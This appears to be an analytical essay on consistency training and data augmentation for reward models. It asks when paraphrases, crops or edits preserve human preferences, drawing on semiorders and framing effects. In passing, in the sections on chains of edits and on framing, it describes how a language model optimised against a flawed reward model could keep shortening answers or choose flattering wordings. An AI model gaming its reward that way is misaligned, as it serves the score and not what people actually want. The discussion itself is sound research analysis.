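# Do human preferences survive data augmentation? The invariance assumption in consistency-trained reward models

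## Reward models, preference labels and consistency training

A reward model is a neural network that scores a text, an image or a stretch of behaviour, with higher scores for the things people prefer. Developers train reward models on human comparisons, then use the scores to train other AI systems or to choose among their outputs. Comparisons take people time to make, so researchers have looked for ways to get more out of each one. In data augmentation, a common method, a program alters an item, for instance by cropping a video or paraphrasing an answer, and the altered copy becomes extra training data. Consistency regularisation adds a penalty during training whenever a model gives different outputs for an item and its altered copy.

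Both techniques come from image and text classification. In reward learning, they rely on the assumption that someone who prefers one item to another would still prefer it after the program has altered them. How safe this assumption is depends on the alteration and on what the person cares about.

### From a comparison to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. This pipeline is now part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

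The recipe also works for behaviour, where it first scaled up. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of *segments*, clips one or two seconds long of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor, or *rater*, could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the dataset. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The learning algorithm needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score directly. With a reward model to score it instead, raters looked at less than 1% of it. In some runs, Christiano and colleagues replaced the rater with a *scripted teacher*, a program that picks whichever clip earns more of a known reward. This makes experiments quick and easy to measure, but the program's choices reflect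 only that reward.

Turning judgments into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers item $A$ to item $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a segment, $r$ is the sum of the scores of its steps. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

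Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose a reward model gives answer $A$ a score of 2.0 and answer $B$ a score of 1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that the rater will choose $A$ with probability $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the rater chooses $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the rater chooses $B$, it is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$. The gradient on each score is proportional to the prediction error, so it is more than twice as large for a vote for $B$ (0.69) as for a vote for $A$ (0.31).

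This loss constrains only the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt, not the scores themselves. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *PerSPL* with two prompts. The answers to the first score 101 and 100, and the answers to the second score 1 and 0. The loss is identical for both pairs, even though the losing answer to the first prompt outscores the winning answer to the second by 99 points. This is harmless if we only compare answers to the same prompt, but it will matter below because one form of consistency training constrains the scores and the other constrains only the gaps.

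The finished reward model can be used for reinforcement learning or, more simply, for best-of-$n$ selection, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used $n = 64$. In both uses, the reward model mostly scores items that no rater saw, so the results depend heavily on how it generalises from the few that raters did see.

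### Consistency regularisation in classifiers

Image classification faced the same shortage of labels earlier. The standard setting there is semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training examples have labels. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of enforcing consistency to work by Bachman and colleagues in 2014. Four later papers gave it roughly its present form.

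Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each image through the network several times, with random changes to the image or to the network's internal activity, and penalised the squared differences between the predictions. They reasoned that the prediction should stay the same because each image belongs to exactly one class. On handwritten digits with only 100 labels, the penalty cut the error rate from 5.44% to 0.76%. In that experiment, randomness inside the network was enough without changes to the images.

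Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, replaced the second pass with a running average of the network's past predictions for the same image, which gave a less noisy target. They also found that the penalty has to start at zero and grow slowly, or the network tends to settle into a solution that classifies nothing. A network that gives every image the same output is perfectly consistent, so agreement between copies is informative only in combination with some real labels.

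Later methods altered the inputs much more heavily. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) trained a model's prediction for a heavily altered copy to match its prediction for the original. It used strong distortions for images and back-translation for text, which paraphrases a passage by translating it from English to French and back. With 20 labelled film reviews, the model had a 4.20% error rate on sentiment classification, lower than that of the previous best model, which used 25,000. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) took the model's prediction for a lightly altered image and, if the model was confident, used it as the label, called a *pseudo-label*, for a heavily altered version of the same image. With four labelled images for each of ten classes, FixMatch classified 88.61% of test images correctly.

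All of these fit one formula. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for an altered copy of input $x$, and $D$ for some measure of the difference between two outputs:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[D\big(f(x), f(T(x))\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled data. The second needs no labels, so it can use any amount of unlabelled data. The consistency weight $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement between copies counts relative to the fit to the labels.

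For consistency training, Xie and colleagues require every altered copy to have the same true label as the original. They use a graph to show why this condition is useful. Each possible example is a node, and an edge joins two examples if the augmentation can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the true label, all the examples in a connected group share a label, so one labelled example determines the label of the whole group. With $m$ labelled examples, and groups that have probabilities $P_i$, the chance that a new example falls in a group without any label is $\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m$. With 20 labelled examples, that chance is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, if strong augmentation links the data into ten equally probable groups, and about 82% if weak augmentation leaves a hundred. This is a reason to alter the data more aggressively, but each added edge joins another pair of examples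 whose true labels must match.

Yang and colleagues conclude that one can push the consistency weight $\lambda$ towards infinity, forcing the copies to agree exactly, when an augmentation leaves the label distribution unchanged, but that $\lambda$ has to stay finite when the augmentation shifts the labels. The weight can therefore be read as a measure of how far the trainer trusts the augmentation.

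### Label copying and score tying

A reward model offers two places to put the consistency requirement. The first is the preference label. In *label copying*, the trainer alters both items of a pair, keeps the rater's original verdict, and adds the altered pair to the training data with the usual loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(T(A)) - r(T(B))\big) \quad \text{when the rater preferred } A$$

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) crops the segments in a judged pair and keeps the original preference label. It also uses pairs that nobody has judged. If the reward model predicts the winner of the original pair with high enough confidence, that prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the altered pair.

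The second place is the score. In *score tying*, the trainer leaves the labels as they are and penalises any difference between the score of an item and the score of its altered copy:

$$\lambda \Big[\big(r(A)-r(T(A))\big)^2 + \big(r(B)-r(T(B))\big)^2\Big]$$

Wu and colleagues used a penalty of this kind on answers and their paraphrases, but their reward model learned from ratings of single answers.

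Label copying and score tying can have different effects. In the earlier example, the two answers score 2.0 and 1.2. Suppose that the reward model gives their paraphrases 1.4 and 0.6. The gap is still 0.8, so under label copying the altered pair has the same loss as the original pair, 0.37, and the drop of 0.6 in both scores adds no penalty. Score tying adds a penalty of $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$ (before multiplication by $\lambda$) and pushes each paraphrase's score back towards that of its original. Score tying is therefore the stricter requirement, because it assumes that the paraphrase is as good as the original, while label copying assumes only that the better answer is still better.

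Consistency regularisation can have an advantage over copying labels to augmented samples when the augmentation does preserve the correct answer. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods in linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. In one of their examples, with 30 input features, 50 samples and an augmentation that disturbs 25 of the features, consistency regularisation leaves an excess error of 0.10. By the same formulas, copying the labels leaves an excess error between 0.10 and 0.60, depending on the augmentation. The consistency penalty directly trains the model to ignore the disturbed directions, whereas with copied labels the model has to learn this from noisy data. This result is for regression with a known correct answer, and it applies to reward models only by analogy.

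Consistency training is also attractive for preference data because the labels are noisy. In *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, Englesson and Azizpour (2021) trained classifiers on an image dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted. Accuracy was 74.3% with a consistency term in the loss and 68.7% without it. Requiring a network to treat neighbouring copies of an input alike makes it harder for the network to memorise a single wrong label.

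### The argument and its second premise

Put as an argument, the case for consistency training in reward learning runs like this:

1. Preference labels are scarce, while unlabelled items and altered copies cost almost nothing.
2. The alteration does not change the judgment.
3. So agreement across alterations is free information about what people prefer.

The first premise is well supported. Xu and colleagues point out that someone must compare two responses to produce each preference label, whereas a language model can generate responses without any human feedback. They are concerned with models fitted to individual users, for whom a trainer may have only a few comparisons. Much recent work is motivated by the same shortage of labels. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) compares three methods. One pseudo-labels existing pairs of responses, another generates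 new pairs during training and labels those, and the third uses a learned threshold to sort single responses into winners and losers. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model without any human-annotated data, using the consistency of the model's own answers and critiques as part of the training signal.

The second premise is in question, and because it is a claim about raters, machine learning cannot make it true. Confidence thresholds do not help much. They screen out pairs where the reward model has low confidence about the original, but high confidence about the original is not evidence of how a rater would judge the altered copy. If the premise is false for some alteration, the training term teaches the reward model a preference that people do not have.

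In classification, one can usually tell by looking whether an augmentation preserves the label. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a crop or a flip, and the exceptions are easy to spot. FixMatch flips images horizontally on every dataset except one of house numbers, presumably because a mirrored 2 is no longer a 2. Xie and colleagues noticed that back-translation gives little control over which words are kept, so for topic classification they used a different augmentation that preserves the informative keywords.

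It is harder to tell whether an alteration preserves a preference than whether it preserves an image label, partly because the margins can be smaller. Most photographs of cats are easy to distinguish from photographs of dogs, but two answers from the same language model may be almost equally good. If two answers score 2.0 and 1.2, the first has a 69% chance of being preferred. An alteration that lowers the first score by 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged reduces that chance to just under 50%.

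The alteration may also change what the rater was judging. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the style. This is ideal for a topic classifier, because style is noise in that task, but style could be most of the signal for a reward model.

Altering a pair of answers might leave one person's preference unchanged and reverse another's. Sajjadi and colleagues could say that each image belongs to one class, but a pair of answers has no equivalent correct label. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), citing earlier studies, puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25%. So if a second rater disagrees with the first about an altered pair, the alteration may not be the cause.

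Preference labels can stay correct under some changes that would make a category label wrong, because a comparison cancels any effect that is equal on both sides. Wu and colleagues give the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks, which keeps the meaning but arguably worsens the style, so a lower score would be fair. If both answers in a pair get the quotation marks, though, the better one should still win. Label copying is therefore sound for this alteration, but score tying is not. Whether "the judgment" survives depends on whether it means the score of each answer or the order of the two.

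## What it means for a transformation to preserve a preference

In classification, the assumption behind consistency training has a short definition. Yang and colleagues call an augmentation $T$ *label-invariant* if, for every input $x$ with label $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid T(x))$$

Each label has to be exactly as probable after the alteration as before it.

Applying this definition to preferences requires choosing $x$ and $y$. If $x$ is a single answer and $y$ is a rating from 1 to 5, the whole distribution of ratings has to stay the same, which is very demanding. For example, if every rater gives the original a 3, but half give the paraphrase a 1 and the other half give it a 5, the average is unchanged but the paraphrase fails the definition. If $x$ is instead a pair of answers and $y$ is the winner, both answers can get much worse as long as raters still choose each one as often as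 before. This version doesn't specify whether the program alters both answers in the same way. It is also stricter than some trainers need, since they may only care which answer wins more often.

### Five claims in place of one

Let $u$ be the score that describes a rater's own preferences, and let $r$ be the reward model's estimate of it. Suppose the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, leaving aside until later that real choices also depend on how someone frames the question. "The alteration preserves the preference" could then mean any of five things. In the table, $A$ and $B$ are answers to the same prompt, $S$ and $T$ are any two alterations the program might make, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do or write.

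| Claim | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | $u(T(A)) = u(A)$ | All the other claims |
| Equal choice probabilities | $u(T(A)) - u(T(B)) = u(A) - u(B)$ | Joint ranking |
| Joint ranking | If $A$ outscores $B$, then $T(A)$ outscores $T(B)$ | The same best answer, if each policy's output is certain |
| Separate ranking | If $A$ outscores $B$, then $S(A)$ outscores $T(B)$ | Joint ranking |
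| Same optimal policy | The policy with the highest expected score stays the same when $u(T(x))$ replaces $u(x)$ | None of the other claims |

Bradley–Terry choices depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so we can test whether an alteration leaves an answer's score unchanged by asking raters to compare the answer directly with its altered copy. If the scores are equal, raters should pick each one half the time.

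### Where the implications fail

**Equal choice probabilities without equal scores.** Rearranging the second condition in the table gives $u(T(A)) - u(A) = u(T(B)) - u(B)$. The alteration has to change the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, but that amount can be anything. The quotation marks mentioned earlier are a plausible example. In one test, Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of the response. One of their prompts asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one lists three animals. Suppose these answers score 2.0 and 1.2, and the added quotation marks lower each score by 1.0. The scores are now 1.0 and 0.2, but the gap is still 0.8, so raters still choose the first answer 69% of the time.

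A transformation can leave choice probabilities unchanged when applied to both answers but reverse their order when applied to only one. If the program puts quotation marks around only the better answer, that answer scores 1.0 against the other's 1.2, and raters choose it 45% of the time.

Even the first result depends on the quotation marks lowering both answers' scores by the same amount. Wu and colleagues expect this, and it seems reasonable, but it is a guess about how readers will react. Twenty quotation marks are more conspicuous around three words than around a paragraph. If they lower the short answer's score by 1.0 and the longer one's by 0.1, the scores become 1.0 and 1.1, and joint ranking fails as well.

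**Joint ranking without equal choice probabilities.** Suppose a program adds typing errors to both answers until they are hard to read, and the scores fall from 2.0 and 1.2 to 1.0 and 0.9. The better answer still scores higher, but raters now choose it only 52% of the time. Any alteration passes the joint ranking test if the new score is a strictly increasing function of the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that scores that represent only an ordering can go through any increasing transformation and still represent the same ordering.

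**Separate ranking can hold without equal scores.** Suppose that every alteration moves a score by at most 0.3 in either direction. An answer that started at 2.0 ends up between 1.7 and 2.3, and one that started at 1.2 ends up between 0.9 and 1.5. The first always wins, although both scores and the choice probability can vary, because the gap of 0.8 is more than twice the largest shift. With a third answer that scores 1.9, the ranking is no longer guaranteed. If the available answers cover the whole range of scores and the program sometimes leaves an item unaltered, separate ranking requires equal scores, because any answer whose score moved would pass an unaltered answer whose score lies between its old and new scores.

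Two of Wu and colleagues' tests on code show how the two ranking claims differ in practice. One adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one. Both programs run as before, so the ranking should stay the same if raters care only about what the code does. A rater who also cares about readability could reasonably mark down a program labeled bad on every line. A milder version adds "# bad" to both programs, and for that test joint ranking is enough.

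**Same optimal policy without joint ranking.** If three answers score 3, 2 and 1, and their altered copies score 3, 1 and 2, the best answer is the same but the other two have changed places. The swap can still affect best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps only the winner, because the language model writes a different set of answers each time and sometimes the best one will be missing. An alteration that keeps the winner the same in every possible set, including sets of two, has to satisfy joint ranking.

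A transformation can preserve the ranking of answers and still change which policy is optimal, because when outcomes are uncertain, the best policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a cautious policy always produces an answer that scores 1, while a bold one produces answers that score 3 and 0 equally often. The bold policy is better, with an average of 1.5. If the transformation lowers the 3 to 1.5 and leaves the other two scores alone, the order of the three answers stays the same, but the bold policy now averages 0.75 and the cautious one is better.

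Even when an alteration preserves choice probabilities, it can change the optimal policy. Suppose a robot can finish a task in ten steps worth 0.6 each, for a total of 6, or in two steps worth 2.5 each, for a total of 5. Lowering the score of every step by 0.5 does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, because both segments lose the same amount, so a trainer who compares only such segments would not detect the change. But the totals become 1 and 4, which makes the shorter route better.

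### What the training methods assume

Score tying, the stricter method, requires equal scores before and after the transformation. In the quotation-mark example, a reward model that matched the rater perfectly would receive a penalty of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ (before multiplication by $\lambda$), so training would move its scores away from the rater's true scores.

Some methods go further and tie the network's internal representation of an item, from which it computes the output, as does the penalty that Yang and colleagues analyse. Two answers can be equally good for different reasons, such as when one is accurate but dull and the other is lively but imprecise. Tying their representations would prevent the final layer from telling them apart, even if a later rater cared only about accuracy.

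Copying a label requires only that the ranking be preserved, but the type of ranking claim needed depends on how the program makes the copies. If it applies a fixed template to both answers, joint ranking is enough. If it paraphrases each answer afresh, one paraphrase may be clumsy and the other good, so the label can be safely copied only if separate ranking holds.

When raters are noisy, a transformation can preserve the order of a preference but change its strength. Suppose that 69 out of 100 raters prefer $A$ to $B$, and a trainer copies all 100 votes to a version with typing errors, where only 52 would prefer $A$. The reward model would learn a gap of 0.8 from the copied votes, when the true gap is 0.1. This error is harmless if the trainer only wants to know which of the two is better, but it matters for reinforcement learning, which averages scores over uncertain outcomes.

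Wu and colleagues separate the claims in a similar way. They write that an ideal reward model should give similar scores to inputs with the same meaning, but they mainly test whether it keeps the ranking, because few transformations preserve equivalence exactly. (Leading reward models often fail even the ranking test.)

### When the correct label changes too

Some alterations change the correct label in a predictable way. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, call an augmentation *invariant* if it preserves the label and *covariant* if the label changes along with the input. Their main example is dialogue state tracking, in which a system records what a user wants as a conversation goes on. If the augmentation replaces "airport" with "bus station" in the user's request, the correct record changes too, so a model that gave the same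 output for both versions would be wrong about one of them.

Huang and colleagues tested this on task-oriented conversations. They scrambled the letters of the place names in the training data, so that "cambridge" could become "bmcedrgia", and changed the labels to match. They then compared several ways of training on the altered data. The table gives the share of turns in which the model got the whole record right, on the original test conversations and on a version with unfamiliar place names.

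| Training method | Original names | Unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| Augmentation with updated labels | 59.2% | 53.1% |
| Standard consistency penalty | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Penalty on differences in loss | 60.0% | 56.1% |

The standard penalty pushed the model's outputs for the two versions together, although their correct labels differed. This made the model perform worse than it did with no augmentation, especially on unfamiliar names, which the augmentation was meant to help with.

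The last row is Huang and colleagues' own method, which compares the model's loss on the original, $\ell$, with its loss on the copy, $\tilde\ell$, each measured against that version's own label. The penalty is $(\sqrt{\ell} - \sqrt{\tilde\ell})^2$. The method also worked on questions about pictures, such as how many zebras a photograph shows, where removing one zebra changes the answer from 2 to 1. When a model answered correctly for the original picture, it was also right about the edited one 72% of the time with this method, 56% with augmentation alone and 35% with the standard penalty.

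A penalty on differences in loss, if applied to preference pairs, would assume that the alteration leaves choice probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry loss falls steadily as the winner's lead grows, so equal losses mean equal score gaps if the winner is the same before and after the alteration. The penalty would therefore push the gaps to be equal but let the individual scores change. In the quotation-mark example, both losses are 0.37, so the penalty is zero.

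Some transformations of preference data are covariant, meaning that the label changes with the input. Swapping the order of two answers changes "the first is better" to "the second is better", as long as the rater does not favour a position. Editing the prompt can also reverse a preference. If the prompt about ocean animals asked for three species instead of two, raters would presumably prefer the answer that lists three.

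Covariant augmentation needs a rule for working out the new label. With a scripted teacher, the trainer can simply rerun the program on the altered segments. For human raters there is usually no such rule. Removing a zebra from an image lowers the zebra count by one, but there is no similar way to calculate how removing a polite opening sentence changes a reader's preference. The trainer has to collect more human ratings, which is the expense that augmentation was supposed to avoid.

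### Chains of small edits

Applying several edits in sequence shows how strict it is to require equal scores. If each edit leaves the score of every text exactly the same, then every text reachable through any number of these edits has the same score as the original.

One transformation in Wu and colleagues' benchmark deletes a random word from the prompt and another from the response. Losing one word from a 200-word answer often makes little difference. But if it *never* made any difference, a 200-word answer would be as good as a 199-word answer, which would be as good as a 198-word answer, and so on down to an empty answer. Since any answer can be reduced to an empty one this way, every answer to the prompt would have the same score. Long chains of connected examples help in the graph that Xie and colleagues use for classification, because one label can spread to a whole group, but in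 a reward model they can erase the differences the model is supposed to learn.

A more realistic assumption is that each edit moves the score by at most some small amount $\eta$. (Yang and colleagues relax their own condition in a similar way, by letting the representations of an input and its copy differ by up to a fixed distance.) The shifts can add up, so that after $k$ edits

$$|u(x_k) - u(x_0)| \le k\eta$$

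If each edit can raise or lower an answer's quality by up to 0.04, an answer that leads by 0.8 can lose its lead after 20 edits in the worst case. If both answers are edited, 10 edits to each are enough when they harm the leader and help the other. When edits are equally likely to help or harm, their effects partly cancel, and the typical drift grows only with the square root of the number of edits, to about 0.18 after 20. Deleting words is closer to the worst case because each deletion tends to remove information.

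Economists and psychologists know this problem from the study of indifference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected to the usual assumption that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, and between $B$ and $C$, must be indifferent between $A$ and $C$. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes his counterexample, in which someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the cup before it. The drinker cannot tell any cup from the next, and so is indifferent between adjacent cups, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

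If a reward model exactly satisfies a penalty that ties the scores of neighbouring cups, it gives all 401 cups the same score and loses the one preference that the drinker clearly has, even though every direct comparison between neighbours seems to justify the penalty. With a finite $\lambda$, the model can keep part of the difference. The mistake is to treat "the rater notices no difference" as if it meant "the scores are equal", when only equality is transitive.

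Luce's alternative, the *semiorder*, builds in a threshold. In its simplest form, which Suzuki attributes to a theorem by Scott and Suppes for finite sets of options, the rater prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when

$$u(A) > u(B) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the just noticeable difference. Suppose that the drinker's score falls by one point per cube and the threshold is half a point. Neighbouring cups differ by 0.01, which is far too little to notice, while the first and last differ by 4.

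The threshold model and the Bradley–Terry model predict different results when the difference between two options is very small. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines the threshold model with Luce's 1959 probabilistic model, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option case. Under Bradley–Terry, the drinker would choose the less sweet of two neighbouring cups 50.25% of the time. Measuring that rate with a margin of error of a quarter of a percentage point would take about 150,000 comparisons. Under the threshold model, no number of direct comparisons would reveal the difference, but comparing both cups with a third can. The drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 51, which has 0.51 of a cube more sugar, but is indifferent between cup 1 and cup 51, because a difference of 0.50 does not exceed the threshold. Comparing an answer and its paraphrase with other answers can therefore reveal a difference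 that comparing them with each other misses.

The chain argument is much weaker against the other claims. If two alterations each preserve the joint ranking of every pair, then applying both preserves it too. A hundred layers of quotation marks could make two answers nearly unreadable without changing which is better, provided that each layer makes both worse by the same amount. Label copying is therefore safer than score tying for alterations that gradually make everything worse.

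Even under joint ranking, an alteration cannot preserve the ranking of two unequal answers if it turns them into the same text. For example, deleting the fourth word of "Kidney beans are safe raw" and "Kidney beans are unsafe raw" removes the only difference between them, so both become "Kidney beans are raw".

### Does one bounded step avoid the problem?

One could reply that nobody trains on chains of 400 edits. The program makes only one paraphrase or crop of each original and checks that the two are not too different. The error is then at most $\eta$, which may be acceptable in exchange for the extra data.

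The semiorder model partly supports this reply. If a rater cannot distinguish a copy from either of two originals, the copy is within $\delta$ of both, so the originals are within $2\delta$ of each other. In the coffee example, a single shared copy could wrongly tie cups that differ by up to one cube of sugar, but it could not tie a cup with one cube to a cup with five.

However, the reply works only if the rater judges the step to be small, and programs usually measure something else. Deleting "not" from "Do not mix bleach and ammonia" changes one word and turns good advice into dangerous advice. Wu and colleagues require some of their altered texts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, using a model that represents sentences as vectors. This limits how far the text's representation moves, but a sentence missing one crucial word may still pass.

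The reply also fails when alterations form a chain. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two texts that each pass the check against the same third text can be 91 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of about zero. This can happen when a trainer alters copies that were already altered, or when copies of different originals overlap. Overlap is likely in preference data, since many answers to the same prompt are near-paraphrases. Some standard augmentations are themselves chains. The back-translation in Wu and colleagues' benchmark goes from English to Spanish and back five times, although they check the final text against the original.

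Even if the training data contain only single edits, the network may learn a general rule from them. After thousands of examples in which deleting a word leaves the score unchanged, a reward model may also leave the score unchanged when a word is deleted from a text that is already short. The penalty does not specify when a deletion should change the score.

The accumulation of small changes matters most once another system optimises against the reward model. An example by Warren Quinn, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. A person wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week they can turn it up by one setting, which makes a negligible difference to the pain, and receive $10,000. They can never turn it down. Every step looks worth taking, but the person may end up in so much pain that they would gladly give back all the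 money to return to zero. A reward model that does not penalise individual deletions and gives a small bonus for brevity creates a similar incentive for a language model. The trainer limited each augmentation to one step, but the language model can keep shortening its answers for as long as training continues.

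## What raters choose and what they would endorse

So far, one score $u$ has stood for both what a rater chooses and what is better by the rater's own standards, but these can differ. People often choose differently when the same options are reworded, and some say afterwards that the wording should not have mattered. From here on, $u$ describes only the choices raters make, and a second score, $u^*$, describes the judgments they would endorse on reflection.

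The claim that an alteration preserves preferences can therefore mean that raters' judgments *do not* change, so that $u(T(x)) = u(x)$, or that they *ought not* to change, so that $u^*(T(x)) = u^*(x)$. The weaker claims about rankings and choice probabilities divide in the same way. Neither version implies the other, which leaves four combinations:

| Alteration to an answer | Do judgments change? | Should they? |
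|---|---|---|
| One space after each full stop instead of two | No | No |
| "15% of patients die" instead of "85% of patients survive" | Yes | Arguably not |
| "Keep the fish in the sun" instead of "Keep the fish in the fridge" | Yes | Yes |
| A dose of 5,000 mg instead of 500 mg, deep in a long answer where raters miss it | No | Yes |

Consistency training is safe for the spaces example, and nobody would propose it for the fish example. In the survival-rate example, a trainer has to choose between matching what raters do and matching what they would endorse. The overdose example is the most dangerous because raters give both versions the same marks. The augmentation would therefore pass a test on raters, and tying the scores would train the reward model to ignore a tenfold error in a dose.

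### Choices that change with the description

The best-known evidence that descriptions affect choices comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

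| | Lives saved (152 people) | Deaths (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain option | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | "400 people will die": 22% chose it |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving 600 people, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die: 78% chose it |

If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 is the same outcome as 400 deaths, and the gamble has the same odds in both versions. Yet most people chose the certain option when the text counted lives saved and the gamble when it counted deaths. The certain option's Bradley–Terry score was 0.94 higher than the gamble's in the first version and 1.27 lower in the second. The ranking reversed even though both options were reworded in the same way.

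Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risks with gains and take them with losses. The result has been replicated. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) repeated the disease problem with 234 Princeton students, and 28% chose the gamble in the lives-saved version, compared with 68% in the other. They also found framing effects in six more problems, and asking students to explain their choices did not reliably reduce the effects.

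A medical example is closer to what a paraphrasing program might do. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) discusses an experiment in which people compared surgery with radiation therapy for lung cancer. When the text gave survival rates, such as 90 in 100 patients living through surgery and its aftermath, 18% preferred radiation. The share was 44% when the text gave the same statistics as deaths, such as 10 in 100 dying. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. An automatic check for equivalent meaning would probably accept this rewording.

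Translating a text can also change how people judge it without changing its meaning. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push a heavy man in front of it. Participants read it either in their native language or in a foreign language they had learned later. In the first experiment, with 317 people, 20% of native-language readers would push the man, compared with 33% of foreign-language readers. In the second, with 725 people, the figures were 18% and 44%. The second experiment also included a dilemma in which switching the train to another track saves the five but kills one person. Language made almost no difference there, as 81% would pull the switch in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

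Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation. Confused readers who guessed would have pulled the 81% down towards 50%, and in a subgroup that also took a short logic test, the foreign-language readers did better. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language provokes a weaker emotional reaction, which would explain why the effect was smaller among more fluent readers. But the effect is probably much smaller than their second experiment suggests. A 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, cites a meta-analysis that found only a very small effect, and only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim.

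For the first experiment, Costa and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into the original language, which trainers also do to augment data. A text can evidently pass this check well enough to satisfy researchers and still lead readers of the translation to choose differently. This matters most for a trainer who translates judged pairs into a new language and copies the labels, or who hires raters to read in their second language. It matters less for back-translation, because the final text is in the rater's own language again. Both uses still carry a risk, since the contrast between the two dilemmas shows that an alteration can be harmless for one prompt and change the judgment on another.

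### The case for imposing invariance anyway

In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman defend the norm of *description invariance*, that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." Two descriptions count as the same problem if the decision maker would see them that way on reflection. Cosine similarity can only approximate that judgment.

A designer can use this norm to argue for consistency training even where raters' labels contradict it. On this view, sensitivity to equivalent wording is an error that people disown once they notice it. Because a reward model should represent what people endorse on reflection, the designer can treat the consistency penalty as a correction to the labels.

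There is also a practical reason to give "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" the same score. If a reward model scores the first higher, a language model trained on those scores will learn to choose the more flattering description.

### Is the sensitivity an error?

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each one implies the other. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that reacting differently to two such descriptions is irrational only if they are also *information equivalent*, meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant from which one the speaker chose. In an example that Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss, a shopper who sees minced beef labelled "75% lean" may infer that beef is usually less lean than this, while one who sees "25% fat" may infer that it is usually less fatty.

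A sensible shopper would react differently to "75% lean" and "25% fat", even though both labels describe the same composition, because the seller's choice of label can be evidence about the beef. Suppose sellers advertise the lean percentage 80% of the time when their beef is leaner than average and 40% of the time when it is fattier, and otherwise state the fat percentage. A shopper who starts at even odds should put the chance that the beef is leaner than average at $0.8/(0.8+0.4)$, or 67%, after reading "75% lean", and at $0.2/(0.2+0.6)$, or 25%, after reading "25% fat".

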